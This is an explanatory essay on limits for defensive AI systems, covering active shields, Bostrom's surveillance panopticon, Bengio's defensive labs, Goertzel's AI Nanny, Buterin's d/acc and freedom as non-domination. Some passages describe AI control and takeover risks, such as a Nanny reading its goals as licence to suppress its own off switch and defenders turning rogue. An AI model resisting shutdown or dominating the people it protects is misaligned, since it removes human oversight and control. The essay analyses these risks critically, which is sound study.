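# Limits on defensive AI systems: protection, surveillance and human agency

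## Defensive AI systems and the limits proposed for them

A defensive artificial intelligence (AI) system is one whose stated purpose is to prevent, detect or stop harm to someone or something. The harm may come from an attacker, a criminal, an accident or another AI system. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can direct it. The protected are the people the system exists to keep safe, and they are often the same people it watches. For example, a bank's fraud detector protects customers by examining every payment they make. A system strong enough to protect people in this way also gives its operator the means to watch, overrule and control them. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have therefore proposed limits on defensive systems, including those that work as intended.

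*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) uses the term "defensive AI" for models that monitor a system, detect anomalies and respond in real time. Developers train these models on large amounts of normal activity and on known attack patterns, such as phishing emails, card fraud and malicious DNA designs, and the models flag departures from normal activity. The most familiar kind protects computer networks. A model trained on an electricity grid's ordinary readings can flag code running silently at a substation, or an odd voltage, before equipment breaks. Such software can also cut off a suspicious connection.

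Air defence is an older example. A radar picks up an incoming missile, a computer works out whether its path threatens the defended area, and a battery fires an interceptor. The Phalanx gun on many warships can do all of this without an order for each shot, because a missile close to the ship leaves only seconds to respond. Scanning for child abuse images is slower and covers far more people. An online service turns each uploaded picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of pictures investigators have already identified. A match can lead to a report to the authorities. Some services also use a model that estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse.

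AI companies run defensive systems to guard against misuse by their own customers. Anthropic blocks its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a user who asks how to make the nerve gas sarin should get no recipe. Companies also check conversations for signs that a user is dangerous. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed defensive AIs to counter rogue ones. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes using non-agentic AI (systems that do not pursue goals by acting on their own) to check the actions an agentic system proposes and block the harmful ones.

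### Three senses of "defensive"

The word "defensive" can describe what a system is for, how its makers built it, or what happens once it is in place. People can easily show that a system is defensive in one sense and then argue as if it were defensive in all three.

A system is defensive by purpose if its operator uses it for protection. The definition above uses "defensive" in this sense, which does not depend on what the system can do. Most current safeguards against AI-assisted hacking restrict a model's training data, its outputs or who may use it. These restrictions rest on assumptions about attackers' skill and resources that weaken as capable agents spread. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) therefore proposes giving defenders agents that can hack. An agent that can find vulnerabilities to fix them can also find them to exploit them, and only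 the operator's purpose separates the two uses.

The value of a defensive system also depends on whose purpose it serves. The online essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo by protecting it against change, warning of coming change, or restoring it afterwards. A fire sprinkler counts, even though there is no attacker. On this view, a defensive technology is only as good as the state of affairs it preserves. The essay gives the example of a dictator who installs snooping models in all the computers sold in the country. Research that makes AI models resistant to tampering, a standard part of AI safety work, would then stop the dictator's subjects from disabling the models that watch them. Tools that predict threats can also predict an insurrection, and a threat detector that picks out dissidents is working correctly if its operator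 counts dissidents as threats.

A system is defensive by design if its construction prevents it from attacking. Bunkers, firewalls and short-range interceptors all qualify. The advantage of this sense over the first is that such systems remain defensive after a change of government. But they can still make their owners bolder. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of a country with better bunkers, which might be more willing to start wars, and whose enemies might attack early because they fear this.

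Missile shields raise the same problem in its most serious form. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after a first strike, a surprise attack that aims to destroy most of the other side's weapons before they can be launched. Suppose a country has 100 missiles and its rival has a shield that can stop 20. If the country fires everything, 80 missiles get through and the shield hardly matters. If the rival strikes first and destroys 85 of the missiles, the shield can stop the remaining 15. The shield therefore makes a first strike safer for the rival, even though it is a defensive system. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country gains a decisive advantage over a nuclear rival only if it can bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. They doubt that even very advanced AI would make this possible, since a series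 of demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

The remaining option is to define defence by effect, so that a system is defensive if its presence makes attacks rarer or less harmful. A reader's comment on *Beyond Defensive Technology* offers a workable test, under which technologies that reward striking first are offensive and those that make retaliation possible are defensive. By this test a missile shield can be offensive, while a nuclear missile submarine hidden from any first strike is defensive, even though it can kill millions of people. A system's effects change as rivals acquire new weapons, so no one can permanently certify it as defensive. The test also counts only attacks, so it would miss the harm if a network of cameras reduced violent crime but frightened people out of attending protests.

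### Active shields and the problem of credibility

In his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, observed that defence had always required weapons that were also useful for offence, and suggested that better technology could end this. He used the term "active shield" for a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack, such as a missile that will launch only after its sensors have registered an attack by someone else. A comment in the online discussion *gradual paths to collective flourishing* paraphrases his later view that outsiders have usually found it hard to tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one, and that better verification could distinguish the two.

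Patell and Guest took up active shields in February 2026 because rivals might start a war if the United States seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI. Washington would then want to promise never to use AI to destroy another state's sovereignty, but it would need a way to make that promise believable. A simple game shows the difficulty. State A may soon gain the advantage, and state B must decide whether to attack first. Let *m* be the penalty A would suffer for breaking its promise and *V_D* what an aggressive A would gain by dominating B. The promise binds an aggressive A only if *m* is at least as large as *V_D*, and the gain from dominating the world could be far larger than any penalty that voters or allies would impose.

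Leaders also change, so a restrained government may turn aggressive before it gains the advantage. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *c* be B's loss from fighting now, and *V_B* be B's loss if A comes to dominate it. Waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *V_B*, so B holds back only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*. If B's leaders think domination would be twenty times as bad as war, any probability above one in twenty makes war the better choice. Patell and Guest add that real rivals would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, in which case a smaller reassurance might be enough.

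An active shield sidesteps both difficulties, because it removes an option instead of attaching a price to it. To reassure anyone, however, it must meet three conditions:

- Rivals must be confident that the weapon really is an active shield, that no one can strip out the constraint, and that the owner is not building unconstrained replacements elsewhere.
- Active shields must make up a large enough share of the owner's arsenal, since otherwise the owner could attack with the rest.
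- Neither the owner nor its enemies must be able to feed the shield false information. The owner could fake an attack on itself in order to unlock the weapon for a first strike, and an enemy could disguise a real attack so that the weapon stays locked.

The third condition also spoils negotiations over the trigger, because each side has a reason to propose one it secretly knows how to fake.

Narrower constraints are easier to trust. A geofenced missile disables itself when it enters a forbidden area, so it has to determine only its location, which is much simpler than determining whether a war has begun. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, are a partial precedent. They restrain individual officers but not the government that holds the codes, which is the party a rival fears.

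The conditions are harder to meet when the constrained system is an AI model. Developers still cannot make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can easily undo its training to refuse. A rival would also have to be confident that no secret model exists, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Even a model that kept to its limits might help to build a successor without them. For these reasons, Patell and Guest list active shields among their speculative mechanisms. They note that a partial guarantee still has some value, because a weapon that would probably work in defence but probably fail in a first strike changes a rival's calculation.

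Drexler's recent summary of his own work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, relies on structured transparency for verification. These are arrangements that let an outsider confirm an agreed fact without seeing everything else. The Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a book chapter about shields against homemade weapons of mass destruction, would build the shield from many separately owned parts that monitor each other and can combine against one that goes wrong. The chapter admits it has no simple answer for the period of deployment, when each side may fear that the other will switch on its shield first. It also acknowledges a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". Here the worry is among the people the shield protects rather than foreign rivals, and they have fewer ways to verify what it does. A government can send inspectors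 to a missile silo under a treaty, but a person whose phone scans her photographs has no comparable way to find out what the scan is meant to detect.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Every defensive AI system senses, decides and acts. It senses by collecting data, such as network traffic, radar returns, photographs, conversations or the proposed actions of another AI. It decides, usually by computing how closely a case resembles a threat and comparing the result with a threshold that someone has chosen. It then acts, for example by blocking a connection, firing an interceptor, deleting an account or sounding an alarm.

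People may take over at any of these steps, and at present they usually do so before the action. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) looked for defensive AI that governments have publicly disclosed, including tools of the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), and found only systems that detect and alert, with an analyst authorising each action. Secret systems may differ. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the vast majority of defensive cybersecurity agents need a person to approve each action, and that the few allowed to act alone mostly handle low-risk work such as sorting alerts. The survey attributes this to a deliberate choice of explainable and manageable systems rather than to a lack of ability. A drawback of requiring approval is alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many false alarms that they stop giving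 each one proper attention.

The need for speed, however, makes human review harder. Nouri looks forward to systems that respond "before humans even know something is wrong", and banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. A critic writing in Nanotechnology Now in 2004 argued that if a weapon must be launched immediately to be of any use, there is no time to verify the threat, and it is tempting to let a computer handle both the verification and the launch.

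### The four limits

Writers have proposed four kinds of limits on defensive systems, and each applies most directly to a different part of the sequence.

One proposed limit is that a defensive system should monitor as little as possible. The Foresight Institute chapter uses the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals whether a bag holds explosives and nothing else about its contents. The amount of monitoring needed depends on the threat. Hardly anyone has a private reason to do something that looks like a nuclear test, so monitoring for tests barely affects privacy. Monitoring for engineered viruses, however, might mean watching small laboratories and, eventually, homes.

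Another proposed limit is that certain decisions should stay with people. Diplomats have discussed this for years in talks on autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to a decision to report someone to the police or to cut a hospital off from the internet. The limit soon conflicts with the need for speed. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* acknowledges that defensive systems are often designed without a real-time override.

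One proposed limit is that a defensive system should not dominate the people it protects. People are dominated when someone has a power to interfere with them that they cannot check, even if that power is never used. For example, if an operator can lock any citizen out of every online service and no court can stop it, it dominates citizens even if it has only ever locked out criminals. The limit therefore applies to the power itself, and good conduct by the operator does not satisfy it.

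Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It applies to the choice of what to collect and where to set the threshold, as well as to the final action. The Foresight Institute chapter proposes that every automated system able to kill should carry a recorder, like a police officer's body camera, with the footage becoming public after perhaps twenty years. A recording is useful evidence, but it provides accountability only when a court or parliament can act on it, and after twenty years many of the people responsible will have retired.

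Each of these kinds of limit can be built into the system or imposed on its operator. Encryption that hides data until a set condition is met, geofences and a model's trained refusals are built in, while statutes, warrant requirements and outside audits are imposed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) favours controls outside the model, arguing that many of the most serious risks come from the tools, data and authority to which a model is connected. Built-in limits work at machine speed and hold when no inspector is present, but an operator who controls the system can usually remove them.

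ThinThread, an NSA surveillance prototype, shows how the two kinds can be combined and how the combination can fail. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, the senior NSA official William Binney tried to build restraint into the system itself. It encrypted the data it collected on individuals and allowed decryption only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with serious crime. The NSA cancelled the programme and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked ThinThread's filtering and encryption.

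## The argument for a powerful protector

Some authors want defensive AI far stronger than anything now in use, even though they know how badly it could go wrong. Their reasoning usually has four steps:

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread to more people, and perhaps to AI systems that no one controls.
2. Regulation will reduce the danger but will not reach everyone.
3. People alone cannot hold off attackers smarter than they are.
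4. Society therefore needs AI defenders at least as capable as the attackers.

People who accept all this still disagree about who should run the defenders. Proposals include a group of independent laboratories, a worldwide surveillance system and a single AI in charge of the planet. Another would spread the job so widely that nobody is in charge.

### How dangerous capabilities could spread

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has been drawn.

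His main example is an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce. In the alternative history, anyone could make a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could warn other physicists, but each warning would spread the secret. If he kept quiet, someone else would soon have the same idea. A government could not rid the world of glass and metal. It could close every physics department, but the expelled physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out.

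Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million fits this description. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000, and civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this example. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is the present world order, which has three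 relevant features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crime by individuals or small groups virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to cheap weapons of mass destruction, and warned about the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

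History is somewhat reassuring too. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points to acid rain and the ozone hole, and observes that worse threats have drawn stronger responses. But those harms built up over years, which left time to respond, and a bomb that anyone could make would leave very little. Nielsen takes seriously the possibility of "recipes for ruin", simple ways of threatening civilisation that people are currently too ignorant to use. If such recipes exist, he thinks the only sensible policy is to avoid learning them.

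### Where regulation leaks

Yoshua Bengio's case for defensive AI begins with the ways in which even good regulation of AI could fail, which he lists in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Some countries will have weak rules or none. Companies and armies may skimp on safety to keep up with their rivals, criminals and terrorists will ignore the rules, and careless people will break them by accident. Legislators may also act too late, since nobody yet knows the best way to measure the most serious risks. Bengio concludes that humanity needs a fallback, which he calls a "plan B" in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary on his website.

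Rules for AI can become outdated quickly. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have required safety measures for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a strong model for about $6 million, and that developers were moving their spending from training models to running them. Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, also sees a larger gap, because governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules and he thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

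A rule can be worth having even if some people break it. Nielsen notes that people are quite good at abandoning dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, and gives asbestos and the pesticide DDT as examples. Bostrom counts only nine states with nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima.

How much it matters that some attacks get through depends on the damage each one can do. Rules that stopped 99 per cent of card fraud would be a great success, but the same rate against the 8,000 bombers in the example above would still leave 80 ruined cities. The case for a powerful protector is therefore much stronger against weapons of mass destruction than against ordinary crime, and an argument based on engineered plagues does not justify the same powers against shoplifting.

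### Defenders to match the attackers

Bengio worries about attacks too large or too intricate for human teams to handle. He imagines large numbers of AI accounts on social media, each of which studies one person and tries to influence their political opinions. He also imagines millions of computer viruses that coordinate in ways no human team could devise, and AI that helps people make biological weapons. He argues that against an enemy smarter than humans, it makes sense to use help that is also smarter than humans.

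This step is weaker than it looks, because intelligence is only one of the things that decide a contest. An air filter traps an engineered virus as well as a natural one, and this doesn't require outwitting the virus's designer. The step is more convincing for attackers who adapt, such as a fraudster who changes his story when the first one fails.

AI defenders also pose dangers. Bengio concedes that no one knows how to build an AI system that is guaranteed to be safe, so a defender could become the kind of rogue it was meant to stop. An operator could also seize control of it for their own ends.

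He designed his proposal around these dangers. Several democracies would support a network of research laboratories whose only mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AIs. The laboratories would be nonprofit and independent of any government, although governments would provide most of their funding. Their rules would forbid them to use AI to gain military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set common safety standards, and might pool some of the laboratories' funding and computing power. It would also work with a global body to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries. The laboratories would pass on useful by-products, for example in medicine, and would probably share some of their safety methods with every country, including undemocratic ones.

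Bengio rules out companies because their investors would push for a larger share of the market and would want to keep discoveries from competitors. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He rules out government control because a government might turn the technology on other countries or on its opponents at home. He therefore wants the democracies to negotiate the funding together, so that none of them alone can attach conditions that serve such aims. He wants laboratories in several countries because cyberattacks cross borders and any one democracy might collapse. Restrictive licensing would not solve the problem of who controls the technology, since it could leave a few licensed companies with dangerous amounts of power.

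The laboratories would share results with one another but keep many of them from everyone else, because published defences would help attackers design ways around them. A rogue AI would also probably be built from published research, so unpublished advances would keep the defenders ahead. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check what the laboratories were doing, and secrets of this kind tend to leak. Spies inside the American atomic bomb project helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb four years after the United States did, though Bostrom reports that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

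If one laboratory went wrong, the others would be the main check on it, because their AIs would be about as capable. This works only while that remains true. In a 2023 passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin doubted that any balance among superintelligent AIs could last, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead. Nielsen agrees, because information industries often end up with one winner. Bengio answers that the laboratories would share their progress, which is reasonable as long as they all do.

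Well-behaved AIs can keep a hostile one in check only if defence is also nearly as easy as attack. If a single missed attack can destroy a city, five well-behaved AIs may not be able to protect it from a hostile sixth.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerable world safe. People could stop developing technology, change human motives, police individuals almost perfectly or create an effective global authority. He thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would itself be catastrophic. He also expects little from changing motives. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would ruin civilisation if they could, might cut the risk from cheap weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would take a thousand such people to ruin civilisation or only one, and if one is enough, halving their number hardly helps. He is therefore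 left with policing and global governance.

To show how intensive policing might become, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse.

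The tag automates sensing and the first round of decisions, and leaves action to a person. Bostrom estimates that if monitoring cost about $140 per person per year, governments could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He adds that savings on ordinary crime and policing might exceed that cost.

He also thinks that governments may be unable to wait until the danger is obvious, because such a system would take many years to build, while someone might turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon within days. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom accepts that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch it on. Safeguards could reduce the risk, such as requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system runs and showing each official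 only the information she needs. But a government can later discard these safeguards, as the NSA did with ThinThread's.

Policing within each country would also fail if one state refused to take part. Suppose a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions, and one state declines to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and says other states would have grounds for complaint. An effective global authority could compel the state to comply. He adds that one dominant superpower could do this instead, as far as the hypothesis is concerned.

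Global governance would also matter for dangers that come from states. If a new weapon made a surprise first strike safe for the attacker, surveillance of citizens would do little to stop governments from using it. Stronger domestic control might even make such wars more likely, since governments have used it in the past to tax and conscript people for war.

Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis provides a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not say whether it outweighs the reasons against, most of which he omits because they are already well known. But he mentions that despots could use the system to survive rebellions, that a majority could stamp out unusual ways of life, and that a captured world government might never permit an alternative. In the meantime, he suggests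 partial measures. For example, governments could track dangerous biological materials more closely, and a few well-monitored companies could make DNA to order so that people would not need to own synthesis machines.

He also limits the proposed power to suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. But a camera that can recognise bomb-making can recognise many other activities. The savings that might pay for the tags depend on using them against ordinary crime, so a government would have a financial reason to ignore the limit from the start.

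### A guardian with limits written into it

Bostrom's panopticon still relies on human officers. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested giving the whole job to a machine. He was concerned with the Singularity, the point at which AI improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict or steer what follows. His "AI Nanny" would be smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance systems and control of a large force of robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while people worked out how to reach the Singularity safely, and then it would give up its power.

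Goertzel starts from much the same premises as Bengio and Bostrom. He thinks that halting technology is impracticable, that mass destruction is becoming cheaper, and that people are losing the ability to monitor what others are building. He adds that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an unlimited AI that one could trust to bring about a good Singularity. He also holds that a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny's rule must end. He therefore wrote several limits into its goals:

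- It would have a strong inhibition against changing its own goals.
- It would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything with a result that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals.

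The Nanny would also have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. This last duty conflicts with the limits. An off switch would be such a technology, so a literal reading of the instructions would lead the Nanny to suppress it. The Nanny would also judge for itself what a majority would oppose and which critics were thoughtful. No court or parliament would enforce the limits, so if the Nanny misunderstood one, people could only try to persuade it.

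Goertzel accepts some of this. He calls specifying the goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he admits that the Nanny might misread even its instruction to keep an open mind. His only answer to the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw after launch is "Oops". He is more confident that the Nanny would not become a tyrant, because he attributes the corrupting effect of power to human psychology and the Nanny would not be human. But even if it did not seek power, it would dominate people, because they could not check its power over them.

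His later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), considers both a Nanny that only delays the Singularity and one that prevents it forever. A permanent Nanny would need no date for handing over power, and that date is the only limit in the earlier list that guarantees its rule will end.

Even with its intelligence capped, the Nanny would need the right goals, because a machine that controls the world can do enormous harm through a badly worded goal. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a later paper, objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and would not be easy to control. It explores a global surveillance state that uses only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. This would reduce the danger of a disobedient machine, but it would return power to the people who ran the surveillance state.

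### Defence without a centre

In November 2023 Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, a reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In it he proposed "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up. Bostrom had already argued for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive first. Buterin adds that the protective technologies should not give central authorities more power.

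He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater tests have already caught earlier outbreaks, and most buildings filter their air. People carry pocket air testers, which receive a software update once scientists have sequenced the new virus. Any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to shrink the outbreak. No one tracks the population or orders anyone indoors, and cryptography protects the data people contribute.

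Buterin's main objection to centralised protection is that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He takes his examples from Covid. He argues that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, although this remains disputed. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a political backlash that could last for decades.

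Buterin made a related argument about AI in the 2023 essay, in passages that Nielsen quotes. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and he feared that similar tools would let an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. Dictators have always needed soldiers who obey them, and an army of robots would remove that check.

Buterin also thinks that weak defences create a demand for strong rulers. Where attack is easy, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, and someone can offer to protect them and then stay in power permanently. Where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, freer forms of government have a better chance. If he is right, tools that make defence easier protect people from their own rulers as well as from attackers.

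He also cited nine polls of his Twitter followers, and in each a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it. Nielsen replies that people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency network are hardly a fair sample. The polls are weak evidence of what the wider public would choose.

Nielsen admires d/acc but has several objections to it:

- Safety is a public good, which markets tend to undersupply, and he does not see how d/acc would make it profitable. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created. Buterin has since proposed new ways to fund such work, including one in which AI models estimate how much each project contributed and human jurors check a sample of the estimates.
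- Technology gives power to the people who make it, even when anyone may copy and alter it. Nielsen's browser is open source, but in practice he has to use it as it comes.
- If recipes for ruin exist, d/acc does not explain how to avoid discovering them.

The objection about recipes for ruin is the most serious, because some attacks have no practical defence. Air filters and vaccines might contain a plague, but nothing comparable would protect a city from a powerful bomb made at home. Bostrom accepts that protective technology may never be possible against some weapons, in which case speeding up defence would not help. D/acc is therefore better suited to threats that people can block at many separate points, such as infections and computer intrusions.

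### If AI advances quickly

Critics concerned with AI safety raised a different problem, which Buterin called the most compelling argument against his essay. They argued that cheap vaccines and secure software might take decades to develop and spread. If AI that matches human abilities is three years away, and superintelligence another three, the defences will not be ready. Society would then have to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones, which means passing laws that powerful people will oppose.

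Buterin's preferred answer is legal liability. He would make users pay for the harm they cause with AI, because they decide what to do with it and liability would encourage them to choose tools that stay under human control. Since some users are too poor to pay or cannot be identified, he would extend liability to the companies that develop the models or offer them as a service. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give the owner of a badly secured data centre a financial reason to secure it, without any agency watching it. He acknowledges that liability does not reach militaries. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, since the damage could exceed what any company can pay and there might be no working court to order payment.

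If liability proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it unless it receives three signatures every week, each from a different international body, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would authorise every machine or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. The scheme would leave consumer laptops alone, partly because a weekly check on every laptop would be intolerable.

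The scheme brings central control back into a theory meant to avoid it. Since the machines need all three signatures, any one body could stop every large AI system in the world by refusing to sign. The all-or-nothing design prevents the bodies from singling out a rival or a dissident, which makes this power much safer than a freedom tag. But a body could still threaten to use it, and someone would have to decide when an emergency was real.

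Buterin treats both measures as temporary. He estimates that a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. A pause would only give the decentralised defences more time to develop, and they must be good enough to work after it ends.

### Attack and defence in computer security

The case for d/acc and for Bengio's laboratories depends on whether AI makes defence easier or harder relative to attack. Computer security is a good test case because attackers and defenders already use AI there.

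AI favours attackers if the same effort now lets them make more successful intrusions than it lets defenders prevent, and favours defenders if the reverse is true. Attackers need to find only one flaw in a piece of software, while defenders have to find and repair them all. However, defenders can search their own code before they release it, and a repair that everyone installs removes the flaw for good. The delay before everyone installs it favours attackers. Suppose an AI finds a flaw on Monday and writes a working attack within an hour, but a hospital installs the repair on Friday. The hospital is exposed for four days, and faster discovery does not shorten that period unless repairs also become faster.

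Attackers may currently gain more from AI than defenders do. Their agents can act at full speed, whereas the government tools that *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* examined in 2026 still need an analyst's approval before acting.

This evidence is indirect because it covers only publicly known tools, and it doesn't show which side wins more often. Better evidence would compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long defenders take to repair it. If much of the defenders' delay comes from waiting for an analyst, they could reduce it by letting the software act alone, but the software might then cut off a hospital's network by mistake.

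## Domination by a protector

Suppose defenders overcome these delays and build a system that stops almost every attack without waiting for a person's approval. The people it protects would be safer, but it might dominate them. This worry draws on republicanism, a school of political philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans value political liberty above all and understand it as independence from arbitrary power. Philip Pettit called this condition "anti-power" in 1996 and gave it its present name, freedom as non-domination, in 1997. His *Domination and Subordination* (2026) defends the theory against recent critics.

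### The kindly master

The theory starts from a Roman image, which Pettit described in an interview with the magazine Persuasion. A slave has a gentle master who lets him do as he likes. He visits his friends, chooses his own work and is never whipped. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, he is free. The Romans thought him unfree because he still had a master, and if the master's mood changed, nothing would stop him from locking the slave in.

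Pettit's modern example is an employer who can fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak as they wish at election time, so the staff still speak only with the employer's permission.

In Pettit's theory, an agent interferes with someone's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a person if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in that person's basic liberties. Basic liberties are choices that matter for living well in a particular society and that everyone can exercise at the same time, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts.

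Nobody can be completely secure against interference, so the theory needs a standard for how much security is enough. Pettit proposes the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to each other because of a power to interfere. Feeling secure is not enough to pass. If a city's police software could freeze any resident's bank account and the residents had never heard of it, they might feel secure, but they would still be subject to that power.

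The master's goodwill does not end his domination, and neither do his moral principles, since he could abandon them. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) calls this part of Pettit's theory the "Externally Controlled Will Requirement". A power to interfere leaves people free only if something outside the powerful person controls it, such as a law that others will enforce. Simpson notes that Pettit once allowed an exception for inner constraints that disable a person, as a phobia does. This exception helps in thinking about AI, because a guardian with no connection to a city's doors cannot open them whatever it is trying to do, while one that can open every door but has learned not to is like the kindly master.

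### Interference, harm and paternalism

People can also interfere without dominating. Simpson retells an example of Pettit's in which a drinker gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only 24 hours after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on his own terms. If she made him wait for reasons of her own, even kind ones, she would dominate him. Some defensive systems also work on the user's terms. For example, a gambler might ask his bank to block payments to casinos and to lift the block only after a week's notice.

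Domination is different from harm. A flood harms people but does not dominate them, because it has no will. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that a slave with a kind master may be better off than one with a cruel master, but hold that both are dominated in the same sense. A guardian could therefore save thousands of lives and still dominate the people it saved. Crime statistics cannot establish that people are free under such a system, even if they show that it is worth having.

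Paternalism, unlike domination, depends on a motive. By the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's definition, a paternalist interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and does so only in the belief that it will be good for them. A guardian that never interfered with anyone could not be paternalistic, but it could still dominate people.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use power over a competent adult against her will only to prevent harm to others, and that her own good is not a sufficient reason. He allowed officials to act when people do not know what they are doing. For example, if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross,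 others should let him. A web browser follows Mill's advice if it warns its user about a suspicious site and then lets her continue, but a bank goes against it if it refuses a payment that its customer has confirmed after understanding the warning.

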